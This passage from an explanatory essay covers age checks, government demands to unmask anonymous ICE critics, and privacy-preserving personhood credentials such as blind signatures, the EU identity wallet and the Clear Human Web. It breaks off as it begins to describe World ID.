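Supporters of age checks point to harms that few people dispute. The British government argues that social media lets adults groom and exploit children and keeps children hooked on an endless stream of content. In its 2026 consultation, nine in ten parents who responded supported a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people who responded agreed that under-16s should not use at least some platforms. Majorities that large are hard to dismiss, even though people who answer consultations tend to care more than average about the subject. An age check also protects children whose parents have never set up a filter.

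Supporters reply that a site can learn someone's age without learning who they are. Ofcom and Britain's data protection regulator say companies must obey both online safety law and privacy law, and may not breach one to comply with the other. Users can often choose how their age is checked. On one pornographic service that offered five methods, none of them a face scan, 55% of completed checks used an email address and 24% used a mobile network.

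A policy of deleting documents works well if companies follow it, because nobody can steal or demand a document that no longer exists. But every part of the system has to delete what it collects, including the parts that handle mistakes.

### The Discord breach

Discord is a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, many of whom use pseudonyms. In 2025 it began using face scans or photos of IDs to check the ages of British users who wanted to see sensitive material. It told them that neither Discord nor its age-check contractor would permanently store their documents or video selfies. Users who thought Discord had got their age wrong could appeal by sending a photo of their ID to customer support.

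On 20 September 2025 hackers got into a customer-support system that an outside company ran for Discord. They later told the news site BleepingComputer that they had used a support worker's account and had access for 58 hours. Discord disclosed the breach on 3 October, saying that the hackers had obtained a "small number" of ID images. Five days later it said that about 70,000 users worldwide might have had their IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. Discord said their figures were false and part of an attempt to extort money, and it refused to pay.

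The hackers also obtained names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff and some billing details, including the last four digits of credit cards. They did not get passwords or full card numbers. Discord cut off the contractor's access, informed the police and data protection authorities, and emailed the people affected. It named the contractor as 5CA, a Dutch customer-service company. 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems or that it had handled government IDs for Discord, and said human error might have been to blame.

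The breach affected a tiny fraction of Discord's users and did not come from the routine face scans. But for pseudonymous users, the leak was about as harmful as it could be, because the files could link a username to a passport or driving licence. The promise not to store documents permanently did not protect people who had sent theirs to customer support.

People whose age the software estimates wrongly are the most likely to end up in an appeal. Techdirt cites research showing that age estimation fails more often for people of colour, disabled people, and trans and non-binary people. Even when the estimate is correct, an adult who looks young may have to take a second check, because Ofcom advises sites to ask for more proof from anyone who appears close to the age limit. A Black adult whose age is misjudged may therefore have to send an ID to join a discussion that a white adult of the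 same age can join with a selfie.

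## US government demands for the names of immigration-enforcement critics

A US agency that wants to know who runs an online account can send the company that hosts it a written demand, usually without a judge seeing it first. Since 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used such demands to try to identify people who criticise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants, or who report where ICE agents are working.

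Administrative subpoenas are a routine tool for DHS, which has issued more than 185,000 since January 2025, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*. That total covers subpoenas for every purpose. According to the ACLU, hundreds were aimed at ICE's online critics in the past year. Technology company employees told Frenkel and Isaac (2026) that DHS used to send such demands sparingly, mainly to identify people behind accounts involved in serious crimes such as child trafficking.

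The demands typically ask for a user's name, email address, IP address and login times. If the site doesn't check names, the name may be false, and investigators have to identify the user from the other details. A site that had verified its users' legal identities could tell investigators who the person was.

### Summonses under a customs law

The digital rights group EFF published a list of known DHS demands to technology companies in August 2026. Seven of its 15 entries rely on a provision of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 that lets officials inspect import records. A customs summons, as lawyers call this kind of administrative subpoena, works as follows:

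1. An official issues the summons without asking a judge. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, reserves this power for special agents in charge and more senior officials, and only for investigations into customs matters.
2. The company checks whether the demand is valid. When officials want records about somebody else's business, the law covers only import records that companies must keep and records that probably concern prohibited goods.
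3. The company decides whether to tell the user. The law requires notice only when the records are with a customs broker, a lawyer or an accountant, so it gives social media users no right to hear about a summons.
4. A user who does find out can ask a federal court to quash the summons, which means to cancel it.
5. If the company refuses to comply, officials have to ask a federal court to enforce the summons, under a section of the U.S. Code's *Judicial enforcement*. The company can therefore wait for a judge's order before it hands anything over.

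DHS's inspector general criticised this use of the law in 2017. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, had sent Twitter a summons to identify the anonymous account @ALT_USCIS, saying it was investigating possible crimes by its own officials. Twitter sued, and CBP withdrew the summons the next day. The inspector general's *CBP's Use of Examination and Summons Authority Under 19 U.S.C. § 1509* (2017) concluded that CBP might have exceeded its authority, because the summons was unrelated to imports. At least one in five customs summonses from the office responsible had broken its own policy. CBP then drafted stricter rules, but they did not cover ICE, which issued 172,679 customs summonses over six years, according to Gizmodo. Some went to schools, abortion clinics and newspapers.

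### What happened to the known demands

EFF's list gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Date of demand | Whose data DHS wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | March 2025 (two demands) | Momodou Taal, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest |
| Withdrawn after the company asked questions | First half of 2025 | A Reddit account |
| Withdrawn after a court challenge | September 2025 | Six Meta accounts that documented immigration enforcement in Southern California |
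| Withdrawn after a court challenge | September 2025 (two demands) | The Facebook and Instagram accounts of MontCo Community Watch, which did the same in Pennsylvania |
| Withdrawn after a court challenge | October 2025 | A retired Philadelphia man who had emailed criticism to a government lawyer |
| Withdrawn, then replaced by a grand jury subpoena | February 2026 (two demands) | A Reddit user and an X user who had posted about an ICE officer |
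| Three demands withdrawn after the company objected | Second half of 2025 | 11 Reddit accounts critical of ICE |
| Contested in court | February 2026 | A social media user who often criticises the president |
| Contested by the company | April 2026 | Ten YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church |
| Fulfilled by Google | April 2025 | Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest |
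| Fulfilled by PayPal | March 2026 | Voices of Racial Justice, a Minnesota organisation |
| Fulfilled by T-Mobile | April 2026 | Georgia Fort, a Minnesota journalist, and others |

Withdrawals outnumber disclosures on the list, but this is weak evidence of how often companies comply. EFF warns that it has probably missed many demands, because most become public only when a user learns of one and goes to court. Demands that companies fulfil quietly are the least likely to appear. Government officials confirmed to *The New York Times* that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some requests, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

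The PayPal case most closely resembles Alabama's pursuit of the NAACP's membership list. DHS asked PayPal and its payment app Venmo for data on Voices of Racial Justice on 7 March 2026, and the company complied on 20 March. Unlike in the Alabama case, PayPal rather than the organisation decided whether to hand over the data. Payment records can reveal an organisation's donors, but EFF does not say what PayPal disclosed or whether the group had a chance to object.

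After the Minnesota church protest, DHS sought data on people who had covered it. Its 3 April summons to Google covered the YouTube accounts of Fort, the broadcaster Don Lemon and the news programme *Democracy Now!*, among others. Google objected four days later. On 12 April DHS sent T-Mobile a summons for data on Fort and others, and T-Mobile complied the same day. One company's objection therefore gives limited protection to someone whose phone company also holds their details.

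DHS has made similar demands of employers. It asked a Minnesota health system for detailed personal information on about 7,000 workers after staff protested ICE's presence in one of its hospitals, according to the ABA Journal. A list that long would include many people who had not protested.

Companies have sometimes questioned a demand's legality without challenging it in court. EFF's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas* (2026) describes how Meta told ICE that the customs law did not authorise its demand about the Pennsylvania accounts. Meta nevertheless told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did so with the ACLU's help, but Meta would have identified a user who missed the message or couldn't find a lawyer.

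Few of these disputes have produced a ruling, because the government has usually withdrawn its demand before a judge could decide. One exception came in October 2025, when a magistrate judge in California ordered Meta not to hand over a user's data. An EFF lawyer says in Military.com's *Lawsuit* (2026) that the government withdrew one subpoena immediately after a judge pressed it, at a hearing, to name a single case that supported its use of the law. The next user to challenge a demand therefore has almost no precedent to rely on. Even a withdrawal may not end the matter for the user. The Philadelphia man told the court that nobody had assured him that he faced no other demands or future investigation.

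### From summons to grand jury

The fullest account of how the government changed its approach concerns a Reddit user in the Pacific Northwest. In January 2026 an ICE officer, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The user commented that Ross had lived in Chaska, Minnesota, and that they hoped he would move to a state prison. Details of Ross's life were already circulating widely, according to The Intercept's *A Redditor Criticized ICE. Trump Is Trying to Unmask Them* (2026). The user's lawyers reviewed the Reddit account and found that its most aggressive posts were the comment about Ross, a crude suggestion for a protest sign, and a complaint about airport security.

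On 4 March Reddit received a customs summons from an ICE agent in Virginia for a user's name, address, phone number and other data. The agent requested, but did not require, that Reddit keep the summons secret indefinitely, and Reddit told the user two days later. The user swore to a California court that the account had nothing to do with imports. The government withdrew the summons on 27 March. Four days later, federal prosecutors in Washington sent Reddit a grand jury subpoena for records covering a period about three times as long.

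A grand jury is a panel of citizens that meets in secret to decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. A grand jury subpoena demands evidence for the panel, but in practice a prosecutor decides to issue it, and no judge reviews it unless somebody objects. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) found that the same prosecutor had signed the subpoenas for the Reddit user's data and an X user's data. Both subpoenas required the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office, so the agency the users had criticised would be the first to receive their names.

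Reddit and X told these users about the subpoenas despite grand jury secrecy, and the users then had a short time to file a motion to quash. Quashing a grand jury subpoena is much harder than defeating a customs summons. Lawyers can argue against a summons that a tariff law doesn't cover Reddit comments, but prosecutors have broad power to investigate crimes, and the user has to show that the subpoena is unreasonable or oppressive. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that only one person had tried this in her 37 years in the job, and had lost. Refusal is also riskier for the company, since ignoring a grand jury subpoena can lead to fines or jail.

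In June 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington refused to quash the Reddit subpoena or open the case to the public, according to *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Defense Center, which represents the user. Outsiders can't assess his reasoning because the case is sealed. The center's *What Happens When the Government Doesn’t Like Your Posts?* (2026) reports that he agreed to pause the disclosure while the user appealed. The appeal was still pending in late October, when the ACLU, EFF and several trade groups filed a brief supporting the user, according to Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026).

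Companies can still resist at this stage. Reddit said in November that it had objected to four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors had either withdrawn them or not pursued disclosure. Whittaker counts the subpoena The Intercept reported among the four, so at least one of these disputes was not over.

### The lawsuit over "Investigation 18"

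On 16 November 2026 four anonymous social media users sued Attorney General Todd Blanche, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington. Boasberg ordered the case unsealed on 25 November. The ACLU, which represents the users, sets out their claims in *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The users allege that prosecutors are using an inquiry called "Investigation 18" to gather intelligence on dissenters and punish them for protected speech. This would violate the First Amendment and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

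The plaintiffs identified 35 grand jury subpoenas connected with the investigation and suspect there are many more. They also point to at least six earlier DHS demands that the department withdrew after users or platforms objected, according to *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026). The plaintiffs have asked to represent everyone whose identity investigators have sought or will seek, so a victory could protect people who don't know they are targets.

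No court has found that the investigation is in bad faith or that its subpoenas are unlawful. Boasberg's order to unseal the case decided neither question. He gave the government until 14 December to respond and scheduled a hearing for 6 January 2027 on whether to halt the investigation while the case continues, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

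The timing of the Reddit subpoena makes the plaintiffs' account plausible, since prosecutors demanded much the same data only four days after ICE gave up. But the same sequence could occur if investigators had come to suspect a real crime, and grand jury secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

The ACLU also says that officials have repeatedly suggested they are building a database of dissenters. Frenkel and Isaac quote a narrower remark by Tom Homan, the White House border czar, who said in January that he wanted a database of people "arrested for interference, impeding and assault". Such a database would not include someone who had only posted criticism.

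The plaintiffs' lawyers say the subpoenas frighten their clients and other critics into silence. This is probably true of at least some people, but nobody seems to have counted the users who stopped posting.

### Threats against officers

The government says it is protecting its officers. A DHS spokesperson told Military.com that the Reddit summons was part of an investigation into threats and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details without their consent). ICE told Newsweek that it investigates all credible threats and denied trying to suppress free speech.

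Doxxing can put officers and their families in danger even if the person posting an address means no harm. The X user joked about donating to the officer who shot Good and included an address that was already on social media. The user's lawyer says the post contained no hint of violence, but a reader could still have gone to the address. A plaintiff in the "Investigation 18" case wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" on Bluesky after a shooting. This is probably a figure of speech, but it might lead an investigator to look further.

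That explanation fits other targets less well. One plaintiff is a college student who swore at DHS, ICE and President Trump on X. The Philadelphia man had urged a government lawyer to apply "common sense and decency" to an immigrant's case. EFF says DHS sent Google a subpoena within hours and that federal agents came to his home.

As evidence of the danger to officers, DHS told Military.com in April 2026 that assaults on them had risen 1,300%, vehicle attacks 3,200% and death threats 8,000%. Its statement didn't include the underlying counts, so the rise in death threats could be from one to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. The Civil Liberties Defense Center calls similar DHS figures absurd and says the department has offered no evidence for them. Even if the figures are accurate, they cover officers in general and aren't evidence that these users added to the danger. As of May, prosecutors had not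 told either the Reddit user or the X user what crime they were investigating. No public account seems to credit any of these demands with helping to prevent an attack, though an investigation this secret could have results that outsiders don't know about.

It is also unclear when doxxing is a federal crime. Past federal prosecutions for doxxing have usually also involved threats or harassment. In May Republican senators announced a bill that would make it a crime to publish identifying information about federal officers in order to interfere with their work. Its sponsors apparently think current law does not fully cover this conduct.

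### The memorandum on domestic terrorism

The dispute over what counts as a threat also involves National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which Trump signed in September 2025. The memorandum directs the Justice Department, the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate and disrupt organisations linked "directly or indirectly" to the financing of political violence. It also makes organised doxxing campaigns a priority for domestic terrorism investigators.

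The argument is mostly about the memorandum's list of beliefs associated with terrorism. Besides anti-capitalism and extremism on migration, race and gender, the list includes "anti-Christianity" and hostility toward traditional views on family, religion and morality. Adams and Gabriele report that lawyers and academics at a Yale workshop thought categories this vague could cover almost any dissenter. On a narrower reading, the list describes what motivates people who commit violence. A memorandum can't make an opinion a crime, so it can't make people liable to conviction for their beliefs, but opening an investigation takes much less evidence than convicting someone, as the FBI's long investigation of the NAACP showed.

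DHS had already sent at least six of the demands on EFF's list before Trump signed NSPM-7, so the memorandum can't have started the practice of demanding critics' names. No public evidence shows that DHS relied on it when asking PayPal about Voices of Racial Justice, although the memorandum's focus on funding makes a connection plausible. Adams and Gabriele explain why a court may not soon decide how far the memorandum reaches. People who don't know they are under investigation have trouble proving an injury, and an organisation that sued might alarm its donors by admitting that it had limited its speech to avoid a terrorist label.

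### Victoria's proposal for a tribunal

The Australian state of Victoria, by contrast, has proposed unmasking people to help targets of online hatred. On 19 July 2026 its premier, Jacinta Allan, announced plans to let the state's civil and administrative tribunal order social media and AI platforms to identify anonymous users accused of vilification. *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* (Stan, 2026) reports that Victoria would be the first Australian state to give a tribunal this power. The government was drafting the laws ahead of a state election in November.

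Such a power could help a Muslim woman who received racist or religious abuse, because she can't take someone to a tribunal without knowing who they are. The proposal also has a separate decision-maker rule on whether the company must disclose the name. By contrast, ICE can use a US administrative subpoena to demand the name of its own critic, and a judge becomes involved only if somebody resists.

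The tribunal would identify people who had only been accused, so the protection for anonymous speakers would depend on how much evidence it required first. If an accusation were enough, someone could use a weak complaint to discover who ran a dissident's account. American courts that follow the *Dendrite* ruling reduce this risk by requiring evidence and an attempt to notify the speaker. An order would achieve little against an abuser who had given the platform a false name and a disposable email address, and that failure could lead Victoria to demand identity checks for everyone.

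## Proving one is human without giving a name

Companies could help DHS find ICE's critics because they held email addresses, phone numbers and login records that led to them. A personhood credential would let a site check that a user is a person without adding a name to those records. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for it:

1. To enforce the limit of one credential per person, an issuer needs some way to check whether someone has already had one, and credentials must expire or require regular renewal so that stolen and borrowed ones stop working.
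2. Each site knows the user only by a pseudonym specific to that site. Neither the issuer nor any site can trace where else the person uses the credential, even if they all pool their records.

These requirements are in tension, because an issuer has to know who people are to count them but must then be unable to recognise them. Adler and colleagues leave open who the issuer should be. A government could, for example, offer a credential to anyone with a tax number, and the system need not involve biometrics. They prefer several issuers to one, so that no single body controls who can prove they are human. Someone who qualified with four issuers could open four accounts on a site that accepted all of them, but a bot operator wants far more accounts than that.

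### Signing a token without seeing it

The oldest tool for proving one is human without giving a name is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982 for untraceable payments. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official signs the outside, and the signature appears on a slip inside that the official never sees.

In a common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic is "mod n", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a number to the power e, and then raising the result to the power d, gives back the original number.

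1. The user's device picks a random token, m, and a random blinding number, r. It sends the issuer m′ = m × rᵉ mod n.
2. The issuer checks that the person is entitled to a token and signs the blinded number: s′ = (m′)ᵈ mod n.
3. The device divides by r to remove the blinding: s = s′ ÷ r mod n. This leaves mᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token itself.
4. The user gives a site m and s. The site accepts them if sᵉ mod n equals m.

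Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the device picks m = 5 and r = 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷ mod 33, which is 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The site confirms that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, which matches m.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. If the site later shows it 5 and 14, the issuer can't tell which of its users they came from, because the 7 could just as well have come from the token 8 and the blinding number 14. Most other tokens could also have produced the 7 with a suitable blinding number. In real systems n has more than 600 digits, so nobody can practically work out d from the published numbers.

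### A code that blocks a second account

Two blind tokens issued to the same person look unrelated, like two cinema tickets. That works for reading a site, but a forum also needs to recognise returning users and refuse second accounts. One solution is for the user's device to hold a secret number, x, that the issuer has signed without seeing. The device combines x with each site's public number, b, to produce a code for that site.

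In a simplified version, the code is bˣ mod 23, where b is the site's number and x is the user's secret. If a woman's secret is 6, a site whose number is 2 receives 2⁶ mod 23 = 18, and a site whose number is 3 receives 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. If she tries to open a second account at the first site, her device produces 18 again and the site can refuse. With numbers of realistic size, two sites that compared her codes could not tell that the same secret had produced both. The issuer must never learn x, because it could then calculate her code at every site.

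The first site still has to know that she didn't invent the code. She can show this with a zero-knowledge proof. To prove that she knows the secret behind 18 without revealing it, her device does the following:

1. It picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The site replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The device answers with 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it sends the remainder, 5.
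4. The site checks that 2⁵ equals 16 × 18² mod 23. Both sides come to 9.

The random 4 masks the secret 6 in her answer. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one possible challenge, so they would almost always fail if there were enough possible challenges. A full credential uses a longer proof of the same kind, which also shows that a recognised issuer signed x, without revealing the signature.

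### The European wallet and age app

No country yet runs the full design, but the European Union is building some of the parts. Its members must offer residents a free Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), compares such an app to the physical wallet in which people keep their ID cards and driving licences. Only three of the 27 countries had delivered a digital wallet by mid-September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official now expects a launch in the first half of 2027 and says practically no country will be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

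The wallet contains a state-issued identity record that is unique to each person within a country, which provides the one-per-person check that a personhood credential needs. However, Porcelli explains that if a wallet presents the same signed record to two sites, they can recognise it, even if the user withholds every personal detail in it. Wallets must also be able to create a separate pseudonym for each site, but a user can delete one and get another, so these pseudonyms don't limit how many accounts a person can open. The European Commission has discussed a version with a limit as a defence against troll farms, but current wallets don't support it.

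Sites that ask the wallet for information directly will also have to register. A mosque that used the wallet this way to check that its online forum's members were human would first have to join an official list. Digital rights groups warned in September that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

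The EU's age-verification app is similar to the wallet but simpler, and sites do not have to register to use it. The European Commission publishes a design that governments can adapt, and seven countries are piloting it. An earlier version of the Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* describes how it works. A bank, phone company or public body checks a person's age and sends their phone a batch of signed proofs, ideally 30, each of which states only that the holder is over 18. The phone gives a different proof to each site. The site can check the signature against a list of approved issuers without contacting the issuer, so the issuer "never knows where the proof was used", according to the Commission's *Threat Model*.

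That is true only if the site and the issuer don't compare records. The issuer created all 30 proofs and could have kept copies. If a site later returns one to the issuer, the issuer can use its signature and other unique contents to identify the person, as EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, points out in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. Blind signatures avoid this problem because the issuer never sees the finished token.

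A zero-knowledge proof would also avoid this problem, because the site would never receive the signed proof. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, a revision in August 2026 made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, with the older method as a fallback, so EDRi's complaint that the specifications only recommend them is out of date. It will therefore matter how often phones use the fallback. In April the Android app was ready for zero-knowledge proofs, but iPhone users were still due to receive batches of signed proofs, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. EDRi also says that several governments intend to depart from the design, and that Denmark's app contains code that outsiders can't inspect.

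The app would not stop sockpuppets, because one adult with 30 proofs could open 30 accounts. It could still become a routine part of going online. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that the EU plans to use it to enforce a ban on social media for children under 13. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) reports that the proposed law would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services, and would rely on the wallet in the long term.

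### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's proposal, the Clear Human Web, would add blind signatures to the wallet. Once each period, perhaps a month, a person would show their wallet to a single registered issuer and receive a fixed number of blind-signed tokens. Their browser would spend one token to open a session on a site. The site would learn that a recognised issuer had signed the token, but the issuer could not recognise the token even if the site sent it back.

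The total number of tokens a person can get from the issuers a site accepts caps how many different visitors they can appear to be on that site. If a site accepts two issuers, which grant 20 and 30 tokens a month, one person can appear as at most 50 visitors that month. But for now, this limit applies to each pseudonym a person holds at an issuer, and a wallet can create more than one.

Tokens also open sessions rather than accounts, so a site can't recognise a regular contributor or keep out someone it has banned. Porcelli says comments and votes would need a per-site code like the one described above. Current wallets can't produce that code within a zero-knowledge proof, so the scheme could be used to control who reads a forum some time before it could support lasting pseudonyms.

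### A subpoena for a church organiser's account

Suppose a church organiser in the United States posts on a local forum as "Naomi", telling families where to get help after immigration raids. A government agency subpoenas everything the forum holds about her. What the agency can learn depends on how she signed up.

| How she signed up | What the forum can hand over | What the issuer or checker can hand over | What the state can find in its own records |
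|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Her email address, IP addresses, login times and posts | Nobody checked her, but her email provider may have her name or phone number | Nothing until it has a name or another lead |
| Uploaded document | The same, plus her name or a copy of the document if the forum kept it | Her name, perhaps her document and selfie, and the forum she was joining | The rest of her identity record, once it has her name |
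| State-run pseudonym, as in China | Her code, IP addresses, login times and posts | The state is the issuer | The name behind the code, and possibly every other site where she has used it |
| Personhood credential | A code that is useless elsewhere, IP addresses, login times and posts | The fact that she enrolled, and perhaps when, but not which code is hers | The same as the issuer, if the state issues the credential |

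With a personhood credential, a subpoena to a site produces no name, and a subpoena to the issuer produces only a list of everyone who enrolled. Adler and colleagues warn that a government that issues credentials may also be able to force sites to hand over their records, so the system has to protect privacy even when the government holds both sets. The per-site code does this because neither set contains the user's secret number.

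The agency would then probably turn to the IP addresses. Her internet provider may be able to identify which customer was using an address at a particular time, and the credential does not prevent this. The forum could delete its logs, or she could connect through Tor, which hides her address. She would also lose most of the credential's benefit if the forum asked for an email address or phone number, perhaps for password recovery.

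Timing can also reveal her identity. If she got her credential at 9:02 and "Naomi" joined the forum at 9:03, an investigator with both records could make a good guess that they were the same person. Porcelli's design has the browser collect tokens in advance for this reason.

Her phone is another weak point because it holds the secret number. Officers who unlocked the phone and extracted the number could calculate her code for the forum and confirm that she was "Naomi". With this credential, officers would therefore find it much harder to identify an unknown speaker by searching records than to test a suspicion about one person.

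The sensitivity of the issuer's list depends on who is on it. If most adults have enrolled, a person's name on the list means nothing. But people who distrust the state might prefer to enrol through a network of churches or a civil rights organisation, which Adler and colleagues' definition would allow. That issuer's list would resemble the membership roll that Alabama demanded from the NAACP. A site also has to know which issuer signed a credential, so each use would suggest the holder's affiliation. Porcelli describes a milder form of this problem, where a token from a national issuer reveals the user's country. Researchers are working on ways to hide which of several accepted issuers signed.

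### What a limit on accounts achieves

An operator who wants 1,000 accounts that look independent would need credentials from 1,000 people, rather than 1,000 email addresses. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. If each credential had allowed only one comment, faking that many would have required the help, or the stolen credentials, of millions of people.

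A site could limit each person to three accounts instead of one, with no way for the site to link them. Someone could then keep an activist pseudonym separate from a profile that relatives know about, and three accounts would still be of little use for imitating a crowd.

A per-site code would also make bans work better. Supporters of ID checks in Britain complain that racist abusers return with new accounts, and the code would prevent this without revealing anyone's name to the site. But it would make wrongful bans harder to escape. Under a one-account rule, the drag performers whom Facebook suspended could not have opened new accounts. In the most advanced form of Porcelli's design, the code changes each period, so a ban based on it would eventually lapse.

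A credential doesn't show that a person wrote a particular post. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a holder could let an AI system use a verified account to run a dating scam or spread false stories. They argue that one such account does less damage than many working together. That is reasonable for public debates where the number of accounts creates the impression of a consensus, but one false member may be enough to harm a prayer group of 20 people. People can also sell or rent their credentials, which weakens the limit on accounts per person everywhere.

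These claims are inferred from the design of the personhood credential. Porcelli classes it as a concept that has not been deployed, so there are no before-and-after counts of sockpuppets comparable to South Korea's counts of abusive comments.

### Who could be refused a credential

A system built on state identity records excludes anyone without such a record, and the Clear Human Web also excludes people without a suitable phone. In the United States, a similar system could exclude undocumented immigrants, who have particular reason to discuss immigration raids anonymously.

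The state could also take a credential away. In Porcelli's design, a government that revoked someone's identity record would stop them from getting more tokens, though any they already had would work until the end of the period. The earlier specifications for the EU age app include no way to revoke a proof, but they require users to identify themselves again at least every three months, and an issuer could refuse them then. Having several issuers protects users only if sites accept more than one and at least one of those is independent of the government.

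A credential could make the web easier to use for people who already hide their network address. The blind-token system that Porcelli builds on began as a way to spare Tor users from solving repeated puzzles. A site that accepted proof that a visitor is human would have less reason to treat a hidden address as suspicious.

### What her posts give away

A credential can't hide what a person writes under a pseudonym such as "Naomi". Lermen and colleagues identified Hacker News users from their posts with an AI system that needed no sign-up data. To match accounts across two separate collections, they had a language model pick out details that might reveal who each person was, search the other collection for similar people, and reason about the best candidates to rule out false matches.

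One test matched people's accounts across film communities on Reddit. Another split users' Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two, much as an investigator might if an organiser switched pseudonyms.

The method uses everything in the text, so the results don't show how much writing style contributes by itself. Someone may reveal more by mentioning their job, their town and a child's illness than by their punctuation. "Naomi" could have an AI model rewrite her posts in a neutral style, but that would not hide that she knew what was said at Wednesday's church meeting. The rewriting might also make her readers think she was a bot.

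### Suspicion and fear

Adler and colleagues suggest that sites could label verified accounts, give them more prominence, or let users filter out everyone else. They also expect deceptive accounts to stand out because they lack a credential. But honest people who refused to enrol would lack one too, including some who refused because a government had watched their community before. The more widely people adopted the credential, the more suspicious its absence would look. People sometimes accuse real users of being bots, though, and a credential would help a pseudonymous activist rebut that accusation. Nobody seems to have measured how readers would treat unverified speakers under such a system.

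People may also be afraid of a system that protects them well. Someone who scans a passport to get a blind-signed credential may see much the same screens as someone whose passport goes into a police database, and few users can check the difference. A mathematical proof of unlinkability might not have reassured the man in *Mapping Muslims* who would not give police his name after reporting a stolen phone. Porcelli cites an older paper on Sybil attacks, which warned that asking for sensitive information scares users away, and responds that only the issuer sees this information in the Clear Human Web. Limiting who sees it reduces the real risk, but frightened users still have to believe that the limit exists.

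Published code and independent audits would help, especially if a community's own trusted experts did the audits, but they can't show what the law will require in five years. EDRi reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to provide their legal identity before using social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video platforms. Turkey's justice minister has announced a plan to require a national ID number for social media accounts, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in February 2026 that he wanted to see real names on the internet, according to Democracy Without Borders' *It's the end of internet anonymity as we know it*. A government that wanted names could order sites to ask for them in addition to the credential, without having to break the credential's cryptography.

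### If someone breaks the cryptography

Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI could not forge a well-designed credential, because neither people nor AI systems could efficiently solve the mathematical problems that protect it. That assumption now looks less secure, since AI has begun to find new attacks. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered by one of its AI models, on certain problems related to those used in the planned replacements for today's cryptography. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the new US standards. The same week, US officials urged a faster move away from current cryptography because of separate, unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in December.

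A successful attack would not destroy every guarantee at once:

- **The limit on accounts would fail.** In the blind-signature example, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that d is 7 and sign as many tokens as they like. A large enough quantum computer could do the same with a 600-digit number. Issuers would have to replace their keys, and probably the whole signature method.
- **Past blind signatures would stay private.** Even someone with unlimited computing power can't tell whether the 7 that the issuer saw was hiding the token 5, the token 8 or another one, because each fits equally well. This protection doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve.
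- **Some per-site codes would become linkable.** Someone who could work back from the code 18 to the secret 6 could calculate that the same woman's code at the second site was 16. Old records from both sites would then reveal that she had used them both.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs would vary.** Some kinds reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, while others keep the secret only as long as a particular problem remains hard.
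- **Recorded traffic might become readable.** An agency that had stored encrypted connections to the forum could discover what "Naomi" posted and the address she posted from, whatever credential she had used.

Sites could recover from forged credentials by switching to a new system, but users could not take back codes they had already given out. Palakodety argues that identity systems should assume such leaks will happen and prevent an exposed identifier from being linked to a person's later activity. Renewing each credential with a new secret would help, because an attacker who recovered one secret would learn only about the period when the user had used it. Sites could also delete codes they no longer needed, though users would have to trust every site to do so.

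## World ID and the trade in verified accounts

World ID is the largest working system that resembles a personhood credential, and it begins with a photograph of the user's eyes. It comes from World, a project that launched as Worldcoin in July 2023 and was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its main developer is Tools for Humanity. By its own count, cited by Porcelli, World has verified about 18 million people. In March 2024 its website showed about four million, according to the Spanish magazine La Marea.

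### From an iris scan to a proof

A person gets and uses a World ID as follows:
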